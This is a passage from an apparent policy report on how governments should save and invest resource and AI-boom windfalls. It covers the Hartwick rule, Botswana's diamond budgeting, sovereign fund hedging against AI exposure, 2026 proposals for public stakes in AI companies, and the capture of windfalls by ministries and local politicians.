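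The rule also assumes that population and technology stay constant. A country with a growing population needs to invest more because the same capital has to support more people, while better technology reduces the investment needed. In *Population Growth, Technical Progress, Intergenerational Equity and the Investment of Resource Rents*, also from 1977, Hartwick showed that consumption per person stays constant if the population grows at the same rate as technology makes capital more productive. His original argument also assumed that machines never wear out. In practice, countries have to replace worn-out machines before they can count any investment towards the rule.

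### Measuring whether a country is growing poorer

A country can apply this reasoning to its national accounts by calculating its *adjusted net saving*, which economists also call genuine saving:

adjusted net saving = gross saving − depreciation − resource depletion + education spending

Suppose a country has an income of 100 and saves 20. Its buildings and machines lose 12 of their value during the year, so the usual accounts show net saving of 8. But the country has also extracted oil with a rent of 15. It spent 4 on education, which the usual accounts treat as consumption although it builds skills. Its adjusted net saving is:

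20 − 12 − 15 + 4 = −3

The country appears to have saved 8, but its wealth has fallen by 3. If its total wealth was 400 and its population grew by 2 percent, it needed to add 8 to keep wealth per person constant, so it fell short by 11. The basic measure leaves out population growth, a weakness Lange and Wright (2002) also note in *Sustainable Development in Mineral Economies*.

### What exporters could have owned

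*Capital Accumulation and Resource Depletion* (Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva, 2005) estimated how much produced capital 70 countries would have had in 2000 if they had followed the Hartwick rule since 1970. The researchers started with each country's capital in 1970 and added its yearly rent from oil, gas, coal and nine other minerals. They then compared the total with the capital the country had actually built up. The table shows the results for four oil and gas exporters, in 1995 dollars per person.

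| Country | Average rent, share of GDP | Actual capital in 2000 | Capital under the Hartwick rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 32.6% | $422 | $1,935 |
| Venezuela | 27.7% | $7,276 | $27,072 |
| Gabon | 24.1% | $16,028 | $28,896 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 23.6% | $10,549 | $29,754 |

South Korea, which had almost no resource rent, had $34,199 of capital per person. Three of the four exporters could have come close to that. Nigeria would still have been far behind, but it would have had 4.6 times as much capital as it did. Zambia would have had about four times as much.

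No country with rents above 15 percent of GDP followed the rule. Chile and Mexico, with rents of 8 to 10 percent, came within 3 percent of the capital the rule required, and Indonesia and Malaysia invested more than it required. So moderate dependence on minerals did not prevent countries from investing, but this comparison cannot show why the most dependent countries failed to.

The estimates for the exporters are probably too high. Hamilton and colleagues lacked data on the cost of extracting the last and most expensive barrels, so they overstated the rent. They also assumed that every dollar of investment would have been productive, which is implausible for a country investing a third of its GDP for 30 years. The calculation leaves out education and foreign assets, so a country that saved abroad could appear to have saved too little. Saving abroad does not explain the results for the countries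 in the table, which all had significant net foreign debts in 2000.

Produced capital is also only one part of wealth. The working paper's abstract describes Venezuela, Gabon and Trinidad and Tobago as potentially "as wealthy as South Korea", but in the journal version (2006) Hamilton and colleagues claim only that these countries would have had as much produced capital as South Korea.

Full compliance with the rule would only have kept consumption from falling, which is a modest goal for a poor country. Hamilton and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter policy, under which a country adds 5 percent of its 1987 GDP to its wealth every year. In 1987, Nigeria would have had to invest 36 percent of its GDP beyond depreciation, which may have been impossible for a government that also had to feed people.

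### Botswana's budget test

Botswana came closer to following the Hartwick rule than most countries so dependent on minerals. Its government regarded diamond revenue as the proceeds of selling an asset and aimed to spend it only on other assets. From the mid-1990s officials checked this with a ratio, the Sustainable Budget Index:

index = spending other than investment ÷ revenue other than from minerals

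If the index is 1 or less, ordinary revenue covers all everyday spending, which leaves the mineral revenue for investment or saving.

The result depends heavily on what the government calls investment. Suppose it collects 50 from minerals and 50 from other sources, then spends 60 on running costs and 40 on construction. The index is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, so the government fails. If it reclassifies 30 percent of its running costs as investment in people, the index falls to 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84, and it passes without changing its spending.

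Botswana reclassified 30 percent of its running costs because education and health made up roughly that share. On this basis, the index stayed below 1 until 1994. Lange and Wright calculate that it would have averaged 1.07 from 1976 to 2001 without the reclassification.

Counting schools as investment is reasonable, since people with more education can usually produce more. Health care is harder to count because treating a sick worker restores an ability the worker already had, much as repairing a road keeps it usable. The African Development Bank's *Botswana's Mineral Revenues, Expenditure and Savings Policy* (2016) therefore recalculates the figures without the running costs of health care or spending on food and welfare. From 1983 to 2015, 46 percent of mineral revenue went to education, 43 percent went to other development spending, and 10 percent was held as net financial savings. Even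 by this stricter definition, the government turned nearly all of its mineral revenue into what it could plausibly call assets.

Some of those assets were doubtful. Defence took 11 percent of the development budget between 1976 and 2000, although IMF guidelines do not count it as investment. Botswana had good reason to build an army, with none at independence and dangerous neighbours, but an army does not produce income to replace diamonds. One budget justified extra defence money partly by the need for a VIP helicopter. The government also classified drought relief as development spending, partly because foreign donors preferred to pay for one-off projects. Public spending on agriculture averaged more than 40 percent of the sector's output, while its share of the economy shrank. If the government had left out defence, welfare and agriculture, the index would have reached 1.21 in 2001.

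The test also had a loophole that let the government save diamond money in one year and spend part of it on running costs in another. Botswana's central bank invested mineral revenue that the government had not yet spent, and its payments back to the government counted as ordinary revenue even if they exceeded the real return on the investments.

No law required the government to keep the index at or below 1. It stayed above 1 from 2001 to 2005, and the national plan that began in 2009 did not mention it. Net financial savings fell from 115 percent of GDP in the late 1990s to 14 percent in 2011. The government used some of the money to set up a civil service pension fund, which replaced unfunded promises, and some to soften the effects of the global financial crisis. The African Development Bank advises introducing binding rules while revenue is plentiful, even if they are not needed yet,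 because they are much harder to introduce later.

Botswana still gained a great deal from its diamonds. It had 7 kilometres of tarmac road in 1967 and more than 6,600 by the early 2010s. Secondary school enrolment rose from fewer than 2,000 pupils to more than 170,000. Lange and Wright estimate that wealth per person, not counting skills, nearly tripled after inflation between 1980 and 1997. However, roughly two-fifths of the increase in total wealth came from a higher valuation of the remaining minerals. Botswana was extracting diamonds faster, so it expected to receive the money sooner, which raised the minerals' present value.

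The schools created a lasting cost. Education and health salaries and other running costs grew to as much as 60 percent of what Botswana counted as investment. A government can postpone building a road when mineral revenue falls, but it can't easily stop paying teachers. The Government of Botswana's *People's Summary of The 2025 2026 Budget* (2025) describes declining revenue, slow growth and worsening results in health and education. The earlier investment did not produce enough other revenue to make up for falling diamond revenue, although the decline does not prove that the investment was wasted.

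Part of the reason may be that nobody checked the projects carefully enough. Public accounts value a new building at what it cost. If a ministry spends 100 on a headquarters worth 40 to the country, the accounts overstate wealth by 60. A private company that kept overspending like this would go bankrupt, but a ministry with diamond revenue could continue. Lange and Wright saw a growing taste for such "monuments" among Botswana's ministries, while existing buildings went without maintenance. In 2000 the government acknowledged that its project appraisal was too weak. Parliament rejected an attempt to slow spending because members did not want delays to their own projects. An IMF assessment later found that the country had no guidelines for selecting projects.

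### What an AI boom uses up

The principle behind the Hartwick rule applies to any asset that loses value. To avoid growing poorer, the owner must invest as much as the asset lost in value during the year. The rule does not apply directly to AI revenue, which does not come from a resource deposit. To use the principle, a finance ministry has to identify what is losing value in an AI boom.

Chips and AI models become obsolete within a few years. The loss falls mainly on the companies that own them, but it also affects the country's total wealth, because a data centre needs constant reinvestment to keep its value. Solow suggested treating technological knowledge in the same way, as a stock that research adds to and obsolescence reduces, but he thought economists knew too little about the process to model it well. The government's main asset in the boom is its claim on future taxes, which can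 lose value in three ways.

**A short period of monopoly profit.** A chip maker earns rent for as long as its rivals cannot offer equally good chips. Each year that passes leaves the government with one year fewer of tax on that rent. The economist Salah El Serafy proposed a way to divide such revenue into income, which the government may spend, and capital, which it must invest. If the revenue stays level and then stops, the division is:

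share to invest = 1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the real return on investment and n is the number of years the revenue will last, including this one. At a return of 3 percent, a government must invest 86 percent of the first year's revenue if it expects the revenue to last five years, but only 41 percent if it expects 30. The share rises each year as fewer years of revenue remain. If revenue is the same every year, this rule gives the same spending as the permanent-income rule, and it too leads a government to invest too little if the revenue ends sooner than forecast. A ministry that cannot estimate how long the profits will last would be safer following the original Hartwick rule and investing everything.

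**A one-time rise in share prices.** Investors' untaxed capital gains are the part of the AI boom most like an oil deposit, because a government can tax each gain only once. A government should invest almost all of the revenue from an unusual rise in share prices, and can treat only the tax on normal growth as lasting revenue. Unlike oil in the ground, untaxed gains can also disappear in a crash before investors sell.

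A balanced budget can hide this loss. Suppose an investor sells shares at a gain and pays 20 in tax, which the government spends on salaries. The budget balances, but the country has produced nothing more, and national accounts do not count the rise in share prices as income. If the investor would otherwise have saved the 20, national saving falls by 20.

**Taxes on human labour.** If AI replaces workers, replacing the lost income and payroll tax can require a fund larger than the whole windfall. Suppose the government collects 20 in AI revenue this year but expects to lose 1 a year of these taxes from next year. At a return of 3 percent, it needs a fund of 1 ÷ 0.03 = 33.3 to replace the lost tax forever. If workers' earnings recover after ten years, a fund of 8.5 is enough.

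The table compares how much a government that collects 20 in AI revenue this year would have to invest.

| What the country is using up | Expected revenue | Investment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly profit | 20 a year for 30 years | 8.2 this year |
| Monopoly profit | 20 a year for five years | 17.3 this year |
| One-time rise in share prices | 20 this year, then nothing | 19.4 this year |
| Taxes on human labour | A permanent loss of 1 a year, starting next year | 33.3 once, in addition to any amount above |

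A country may face more than one of these losses. If the AI profits last five years and AI also permanently reduces revenue from labour taxes, the government would have to invest 50.6, more than two and a half years of its windfall. It could build up that amount over several years or find the money elsewhere. If the profits stay within the country, changing the tax system to cover them may be easier than saving enough to replace the lost revenue. A country whose workers lose income to a foreign AI company has less to tax and a stronger reason to save.

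A fund that replaces lost tax also does nothing directly for the workers. If their wages fall by 4 and the government loses 1 in tax, the fund replaces only a quarter of the total loss. Some of what people value in work, such as status and companionship, may be as hard to replace as Norgaard's forest.

Adjusted net saving would miss much of the damage to workers. It counts education spending as saving but subtracts nothing when existing skills lose value. If a government trains clerks for jobs that AI then takes over, the measure rises by the full cost of the training, even though the training has created no lasting wealth. After decades of heavy spending on schools, Botswana already had high unemployment among educated young people and skills shortages in private companies. Governments with AI revenue will want to count training, power grids and public data centres as investment. Before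 they do, an independent appraisal should estimate what each project will return and how soon it will become obsolete, and they should count only the value it supports.

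## Choosing investments that do not fall with AI revenue

A government that saves AI revenue by buying shares in the companies that produced it adds to a risk it already carries through its taxes. At a 21 percent corporate tax rate, the US Treasury collects $21 of every extra $100 of taxable profit, much as if it owned 21 percent of the company without voting rights. California has a similar stake through its taxes on capital gains and stock-based pay. Neither government can sell its stake to reduce the risk.

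### What oil exporters should hold

Oil exporters can also hold investments that fall with their revenue. Van den Bremer, van der Ploeg and Wills (2015), in *The elephant in the ground*, point out that exporters typically invest their funds as if they owned no oil. Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth about $840 billion when they wrote. The country's proven oil and gas reserves were worth about twice as much at 2013 prices, before extraction costs, yet the fund's management mandate did not mention oil.

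In their model, a country first decides what share of its total wealth, above and below ground, it wants in each risky asset. It then works out how much of that asset the fund should hold:

holding = target share × (fund + oil wealth) − β × oil wealth

Here β is the percentage by which oil wealth tends to change when the asset's price changes by 1 percent. The first term makes the fund hold more of every risky asset, because the country has oil wealth in addition to the fund. The second term makes it hold less of any asset that rises and falls with oil.

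Suppose a country has a fund of 100 and oil worth 100, and wants 40 percent of its total wealth in shares. If oil and share prices are unrelated, the fund should hold 80 in shares. If β is 0.5, the oil already behaves like 50 in shares, so the fund should hold only 30. Once the country has sold all its oil and saved the proceeds, the fund is worth 200 and should hold 80 in shares. The proportion of the fund held in shares therefore rises from 30 to 40 percent as the oil runs out.

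Following the model exactly could mean *short selling*, or betting that the price of certain shares will fall, on a scale larger than the fund itself. Van den Bremer and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because trading is expensive and the link between oil and share prices keeps changing. For Norway, they suggested a simpler approach that adjusts only the mix of shares and bonds. In *Norway right reassess its sovereign wealth fund*, an article for the economics website VoxEU, they calculate that the fund should have held no shares in 1990, 45 percent in 2014 and 60 percent once the oil is gone. They also suggest spending a fixed share of Norway's total wealth each year, including the oil, instead of a fixed share of the fund. They estimate that the two changes together would provide up to 60 percent of the benefit of the full strategy. A country that cannot hedge all of its risk should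 also spend less at first to build up more savings.

The model leaves out future tax revenue, but the same arithmetic works for it. Suppose a government has a fund of 100, expects future AI taxes with a present value of 100, and wants its exposure to AI shares to be 10 percent of its total wealth of 200, or 20. If the value of those taxes moves one for one with AI shares, the fund should hold 20 − 100 = −80 in AI shares, which means betting 80 against the companies the government taxes. No finance minister is likely to defend that in public, so the nearest practical choice is to hold no AI shares.

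### When AI profits halve

Suppose two governments each collect 20 a year in AI taxes and have a fund of 100. One fund holds AI shares, and the other holds assets whose value doesn't depend on AI. AI profits, AI share prices and AI tax revenue then fall by half and stay there for five years.

| | Fund in AI shares | Fund in unrelated assets |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the fund | 50 | 0 |
| Tax lost over five years | 50 | 50 |
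| Total loss | 100 | 50 |
| Years for which the fund could replace the lost tax | 5 | 10 |

The first government loses half its savings just as it needs them. If AI profits had doubled instead, its fund would have gained 100 and the second government's fund nothing, but both governments would have collected an extra 20 a year in tax. The second government gives up a gain in a year when it has plenty of money in return for protection in a bad year, which is a reasonable exchange. Revenue could fall further than in this example if a government relies on capital gains tax, which could almost disappear if share prices halved.

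The advice reverses for a government that loses revenue when AI succeeds. Suppose a country has no AI industry and, as in the earlier example of lost labour taxes, would need a fund of 33.3 to replace the revenue it would lose if AI replaced many of its workers. If AI shares would triple in that case, the government could protect itself by buying 16.7 of them now, which would gain about 33.3. If AI did worse than expected and the shares halved, the government would lose 8.3 but keep its wage taxes. Share prices already reflect investors' expectations, so the protection works only if AI does better than they expect.

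Many governments face both risks. The US government taxes AI profits and capital gains but relies mostly on taxes on labour. Whether it should own more or fewer AI shares depends on which effect is larger, and the budget models differ on that.

### Norway's exposure to AI

Buying shares in thousands of companies no longer does much to reduce a government's exposure to AI. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter from the central bank that manages Norway's fund, explains that a few large companies make up a growing part of the global share index, mainly because of the US market and expectations about AI. Many of the largest depend on the same things, including returns on AI infrastructure, US technology regulation and the supply of advanced chips. The share prices of companies outside the technology sector also partly reflect the gains investors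 expect those companies to make from AI, so the index is more exposed to AI than the weight of its technology shares suggests.

The fund's managers estimate how much it would lose if AI failed to deliver the productivity gains that investors expect. Their estimate rose from 18 percent in the 2024 test to 35 percent in the 2025 test because the index had become more concentrated and the scenario was more severe. The table shows the later estimate, from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*.

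| | Value at end of 2025, billion kroner | Change | Gain or loss, billion kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and other real assets | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

These scenarios are deliberately extreme and are not forecasts. But if the fund in the earlier example had held Norway's mix, it would have fallen from 100 to 65. The remaining 65 would replace the lost tax for six and a half years, only a little better than if the fund had held AI shares alone.

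Bonds gain in this scenario because the managers assume that central banks would cut interest rates. In their three other scenarios, which include a trade conflict and a regional debt crisis, bonds fall along with shares. Both also fell in 2022, when interest rates rose. The managers calculate that a repeat would reduce the value of the fund's current shares by 21.5 percent and its bonds by 14.4 percent. California's revenue also dropped sharply in 2022-23, so a reserve in long-term bonds would have shrunk just as the state needed it. Short-term government bonds earn less but lose little when rates rise, so they are a better choice for money that a government may need in the next slump.

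A fund could also cap its holdings of large companies or technology shares. Norges Bank advises against this, partly because a sector cap would miss AI exposure in other sectors, and a cap on single companies would stop working if a company split in two. It also calculates that tighter caps on individual companies would have consistently lowered returns since 1994. This is not surprising, because the largest companies did unusually well in that period. Earlier peaks in US stock market concentration, in the late 1960s and around 2000, were each followed by about a decade of weak returns, but two cases are too few to be conclusive.

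Norges Bank's advice is sensible for Norway, which taxes few AI companies. A government that depends on AI taxes has a better reason for a cap, because it can accept a somewhat lower return to protect its budget. Norges Bank also sees a case for gradually buying more unlisted assets, which would spread the fund's risks more widely.

Even Norway's budget is exposed to a fall in share prices, because the country's fund pays for 25 percent of it. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, gave an extreme example in an August talk, *The Finance Speech* (2026). If shares lost 80 percent of their value, as in the Great Depression, the fund would shrink by more than half, and permitted spending from it would fall from 579 billion kroner a year to about 290 billion. Tax revenue could fall at the same time. Norway's rules require the fund to buy shares after a crash to keep them near 70 percent of the total,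 which has worked well in past recoveries, but a government that needs to withdraw large sums in a crash cannot do the same.

### Investing abroad or at home

Most sovereign wealth funds invest mainly abroad. *From fiscal stabilization to economic diversification* (Chang and Lebdioui, 2020) cites a sample of 60 funds that had placed 84 percent of their investments overseas. A government can buy foreign assets as fast as its revenue arrives, without pushing up wages at home. Investing at home is slower because a country has limited *absorptive capacity*, the amount it can invest in a year before it runs short of good projects and people to carry them out.

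Suppose a country can build 10 billion of worthwhile projects a year, but its government tries to build 30 billion. If the extra demand raises construction costs by a quarter, the money buys only 24 billion of building at the old prices, and much of it goes to projects that officials had ranked lower. The government would do better to keep 20 billion abroad and spend it at home as the country trains more engineers and planners.

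Funds that invest at home are also easier to abuse. Research by Andrew Bauer, cited by Chang and Lebdioui, found that funds barred from domestic investment, such as those of Botswana, Chile and Norway, generally met their targets for returns. Funds that could invest or spend at home, such as those of Angola, Nigeria and Russia, often became channels for corruption. The countries in the first group also have better institutions on the whole, so the ban may explain only part of the difference.

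Chang and Lebdioui nevertheless think that the standard advice to save abroad leaves a country dependent on one resource. Foreign shares can help a copper exporter survive a fall in the copper price, but they do not create an industry to replace copper if demand disappears. Chang and Lebdioui recommend gradually increasing investment at home, especially in industries that can export, so that the country learns to invest well as it goes. Their case is strongest for poor countries, where a new port may return far more than foreign bonds.

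Places with large AI windfalls, such as California and South Korea, are mostly rich and already have good access to capital. But they depend on a few companies, so they too have reason to develop other industries. Domestic investment protects them only if it stays useful when the AI industry does badly. A public data centre would earn least in an AI slump, while a water system or railway would keep most of its value.

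Foreign assets have risks of their own. Norway set up an earlier reserve fund in 1904 and invested it in British, French and German government bonds, then considered among the safest assets in the world. After the First World War, the fund had lost much of its value, and Norway closed it in 1925, according to Tangen. Norges Bank also warns that another government could freeze or confiscate the present fund's assets. Spreading investments across many countries limits such losses but does not rule them out.

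### Proposals for public shareholdings

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed a different kind of fund, one that would own shares in the AI companies themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest version, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. It would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. The company would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the Treasury 50 percent ownership. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and if its total value stayed the same, each existing share would lose half its value.

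Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also owe the Treasury one share for every share it issued later, including those it gave employees. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. If it underpaid, the Treasury's stake would rise to 60 percent.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission's goals would include worker welfare, public safety and the fund's solvency, and the directors it appointed could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests. With half the shareholder votes, the commission could block a decision,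 and could usually win one if the other shareholders disagreed among themselves.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments, health care, education, housing and similar purposes. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders' office estimates that this would initially provide more than $1,000 per person.

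OpenAI had already suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company leaves governments and AI companies to work out how to fund it. The fund could hold a diversified mix of long-term assets, including AI companies and the businesses that use their products.

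In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered the US government 5 percent of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Under the proposal, other AI developers would give similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said the shares might go into Trump accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children.

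President Trump has supported the idea without settling any terms. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his June 5 remark about the public and the AI companies: "You make them a partnership in this revolution." In February 2025, he had ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but only Congress can create one, and it has not.

| Proposal | Owner of the shares | Who votes | Who receives the income |
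|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A trust fund in the US Treasury | The seven-member commission | The public, through payments and services that Congress approves |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | The fund | Not specified | Citizens, possibly through direct payments |
| Altman's reported offer | A public fund, or citizens through their accounts | Not settled | Not settled |
| Trump's statements | "The American public" | Not specified | Not specified |

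None of these proposals has advanced far since the summer. Sanders's bill was still in committee in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join when news of Altman's offer broke. In October, the blogger Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) cited a news report that Altman had privately denied any such plan. It also quoted Trump's answer to TIME that month about taking a stake: "I might. Maybe I could do that."

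### Would the shares pay?

Sanders expects the payments to come from company dividends, although he acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5 percent dividend on that half would pay the Treasury $350 billion a year. The companies would have to pay their other shareholders at the same rate, bringing the total to $700 billion a year, which is more than Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on AI in the United States in 2026.

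Cameron estimates that technology companies typically pay dividends about a tenth as high. At that rate, each American would get about $100 a year. The commission could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest. The fund could also sell shares. The bill's text says only that no payout may require a sale, although Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to sell.

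The levy would also reduce the government's revenue from capital gains tax. Suppose investors paid $400 for shares that are now worth $1,000. If the levy halves the value of their holding, the Treasury receives shares worth $500, but the investors' taxable gain falls from $600 to $100. At a tax rate of 20 percent, the government eventually loses $100 in tax. The loss would be smaller in practice because pension funds and some other investors do not pay this tax. California would also lose tax revenue but would receive none of the shares.

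The federal government would have paid nothing for the shares, and Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in value. But if the shares fell by 53 percent, as in Norway's test, the yearly payment would drop from about $1,000 to about $480 per person. The cut would come quickly because the bill averages the fund's value only over the months of a single year. Tax revenue from AI would probably be falling too.

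### Saving, taking shares or borrowing

Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects that Sanders would instead take property from private owners. DeHaven also sees a conflict of interest in the government regulating companies it partly owns. Sanders argues in the bill that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from books, art, computer code and conversations that the public created.

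How a government fills its fund affects how well the fund protects it from a fall in AI revenue. A government that saves $100 of revenue gives up $100 of spending, but it can buy assets unrelated to AI and still have $100 after a crash. If it instead takes $100 of AI shares from the companies, it gives up little at first but has only $50 left when the shares halve in value. If it borrows $100 to buy the same shares, it ends up with $50 of shares and $100 of debt, plus interest. In all three cases, it also loses AI tax revenue.

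For a government already in debt, taking shares differs less from borrowing to buy them than it seems. The US government could sell donated shares and repay some of its debt. If it keeps the shares, it is in effect borrowing to invest in AI.

In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel. That stake is now worth five times what the government paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). Supporters of public shareholdings can cite this gain, but one very good investment is weak evidence of what the next one will earn. Wilkins and Tucker rely more on a democratic argument, that the public should have a say in how a few companies change work and public debate.

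A better financial argument is that shares can capture value that taxes miss. A company can lower its tax bill by expensing new equipment or shifting profits abroad, but its share price still reflects what investors expect it to earn worldwide. Shares could also make up for lost taxes on wages if AI replaced many workers. Both arguments support a moderate stake more for the federal government than for California, whose revenue already depends heavily on technology shares.

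A government could also accept AI shares and then sell them to buy other assets, which is close to what OpenAI's diversified fund would do. It could probably sell a $42.6 billion stake within a year or two without much effect on the price. Selling $7 trillion of shares would take far longer, and the commission would lose votes with every sale. Sanders wants those votes so that the public can slow AI down, but slowing AI down would reduce the value of the shares meant to pay for the dividend.

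## Protecting the money from insiders and lobbies

A government can invest its AI revenue sensibly and still lose money to people who influence how it is used. *Capture* is control of public money or regulation by those who gain privately from it. Some capture is theft, but much of it is legal. For example, a minister can steer a windfall to a home region, or a company can persuade a minister to grant a tax break, in which case the treasury never collects the money.

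### Several groups sharing one treasury

*Are Windfalls a Curse?* (Tornell and Lane, 1994) models a country where several powerful groups, such as spending ministries, provinces and state-owned companies, can draw on the same budget. A group can leave money in the treasury, where it earns a good return but rivals may take it. Or it can move the money into something only it controls, such as an unprofitable project that employs its supporters. The money earns less there but is safe from rivals.

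Suppose two ministries can draw on a treasury that holds 100 and earns 6 percent a year. Money that a ministry has moved out of its rival's reach earns 2 percent. In the model, each ministry ends up taking 4 a year. Money left in the treasury then earns a ministry 2 percent (6 percent minus the 4 percent its rival takes), the same as money it has moved, so it gains nothing by taking more or less.

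A boom then raises the treasury's return to 10 percent. Each ministry can now take 8 a year and still leave its rival with a return of 2 percent. The treasury earns 4 more than before, but the two ministries together take 8 more. It was shrinking by 2 a year before the boom, and now it shrinks by 6. For any number of groups n above one, the model gives:

extra taking = extra revenue × n ÷ (n − 1)

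Two groups take twice the gain, and five groups take 1.25 times as much as the gain. Tornell and Lane call this overspending a *voracity effect*. Even the competing groups gain nothing from the boom, because they now hold more of their wealth in low-return projects. A group with sole control has no rivals, so it saves a temporary windfall to spread the benefit over later years.

The model predicts that countries with divided control over the budget will spend more than their whole windfall. Tornell and Lane compare three countries that gained when a 1975 frost destroyed many coffee trees and drove up the price of coffee. In Cameroon, where control was unified, the windfall was worth 9 percent of GDP and the current account (roughly what a country earns abroad minus what it spends there) improved by 0.4 percent of GDP. Control was divided in Costa Rica and Côte d'Ivoire, where current accounts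 worsened by 1.7 and 5.7 percent of GDP despite larger windfalls of 11 and 20 percent.

After oil prices rose in 1979, Nigeria's state governments competed for federal oil money, and the country built two large steel mills in different regions. Each mill was supposed to cost $1 billion, but they cost $4 billion and $2 billion, and neither ever ran above a quarter of its capacity.

These cases fit the theory well, but there are only a few of them. Tornell and Lane chose countries where scholars already agreed on who controlled the budget, and knowing how each boom ended may have influenced their judgment. *Commodity Windfalls, Polarization, and Net Foreign Assets* (2011) tests the theory more broadly, across 145 countries from 1970 to 2007. Commodity booms increased net foreign assets only where the population was ethnically homogeneous. In highly polarized countries, those assets fell and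 government consumption rose sharply. This supports the theory if ethnic division is a good measure of divided control over the budget, but an ethnically divided country can still have a strong finance ministry.

*The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) limits its theory to countries without strong legal and political institutions. The theory is therefore a poor forecast for California or South Korea, where no ministry can take money from the treasury on its own authority. It is more useful as a warning against creating new funds of AI revenue that several agencies can spend without the legislature's approval.

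### A leader who wants to stay in office

A windfall can also go to waste when one leader controls the whole budget. In the model in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005), a leader facing an election can keep the resource income or use it to win votes. Voters have little reason to believe a promise of cash after the election, because the leader gains nothing by paying once the votes are in. A public job is a more credible offer, since the leader can hire people before the election and would be worse off for firing them afterwards. These jobs are wasteful because the workers would produce more in private firms.

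Suppose a leader can raise the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points by spending 10 million on unnecessary jobs. If another term is worth 50 million to the leader, the expected gain from the jobs is only 5 million, so the leader does not create them. If a boom raises the value of another term to 200 million, the expected gain rises to 20 million, and the leader creates the jobs.

The model predicts that booms will enlarge the public payroll, but the damage will depend on institutions. A country that hires officials on merit gives its leader fewer jobs to hand out. In *Political foundations of the resource curse*, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2008) later acknowledged that the original mathematics fails under a more reasonable version of one assumption, but they showed that a simpler model produces the same results.

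Leaders may be less tempted to buy support with AI revenue than with a steady oil income, because AI revenue is so uncertain. In *The Political Economy of Public Income Volatility* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2015), volatile revenue makes future office less valuable, which weakens the incentive to buy support. But volatility also makes the leader less likely to be re-elected, and therefore less concerned about costs that arrive after the election.

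### Brazil's oil towns

Brazil is an unusually good place to study what local politicians do with a windfall. The law assigns offshore oil royalties to coastal municipalities largely according to lines drawn from the shore out to the oil fields. A town can receive a large sum because of where it is on the coast, even if it has little oil industry and had no say in the drilling.

The economists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels compared municipalities with different amounts of oil. Those with more oil collected more revenue and reported spending more on public services, but the services and living standards improved little, if at all. Caselli and Michaels concluded that much of the money had gone missing. Their comparison cannot distinguish money that officials stole from money they wasted on overpriced or useless projects.

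Royalty payments to Brazil's municipalities rose from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008, adjusted for inflation. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2011) found that the municipalities that received the most hired many more people, but found no significant improvement in education or health services. In the 2000 election, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, or about a third, but this advantage had disappeared in the 2004 and 2008 elections.

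The hiring fits the model of Robinson and colleagues, but the later election results do not. Mayors also expanded the payroll before the 2004 election, but it did not help them. Monteiro and Ferraz think voters did not know at first how large the royalties were and took the new jobs as a sign of a capable mayor. As voters learned more and saw no better services, they stopped rewarding the mayors. In 2008, mayors found it harder to win re-election in towns with local media.

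*The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Corruption* (Baragwanath Vogel, 2020) is less optimistic about voters. It argues that royalties draw corrupt candidates into Brazilian politics and make it harder for voters to tell who is honest, which leads to repeated corruption and re-election. But Monteiro and Ferraz found only a limited effect on who ran for office. Across countries, *Essays on Oversized Public Employment and Rentier States* (Mata Lorenzo, 2022) links larger resource rents to more public employment, but only in democracies with low productivity and high inequality. The evidence that windfalls lead to unnecessary public jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that those jobs keep leaders in power.

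### Capture through tax breaks

Companies can capture a windfall before it becomes public revenue. Addison and Roe (2024), in *Extractive industries*, note that illicit payments have secured some mining and oil concessions on very favourable terms. They also warn against leaving a resource to one specialist ministry, which may pursue its own agenda.

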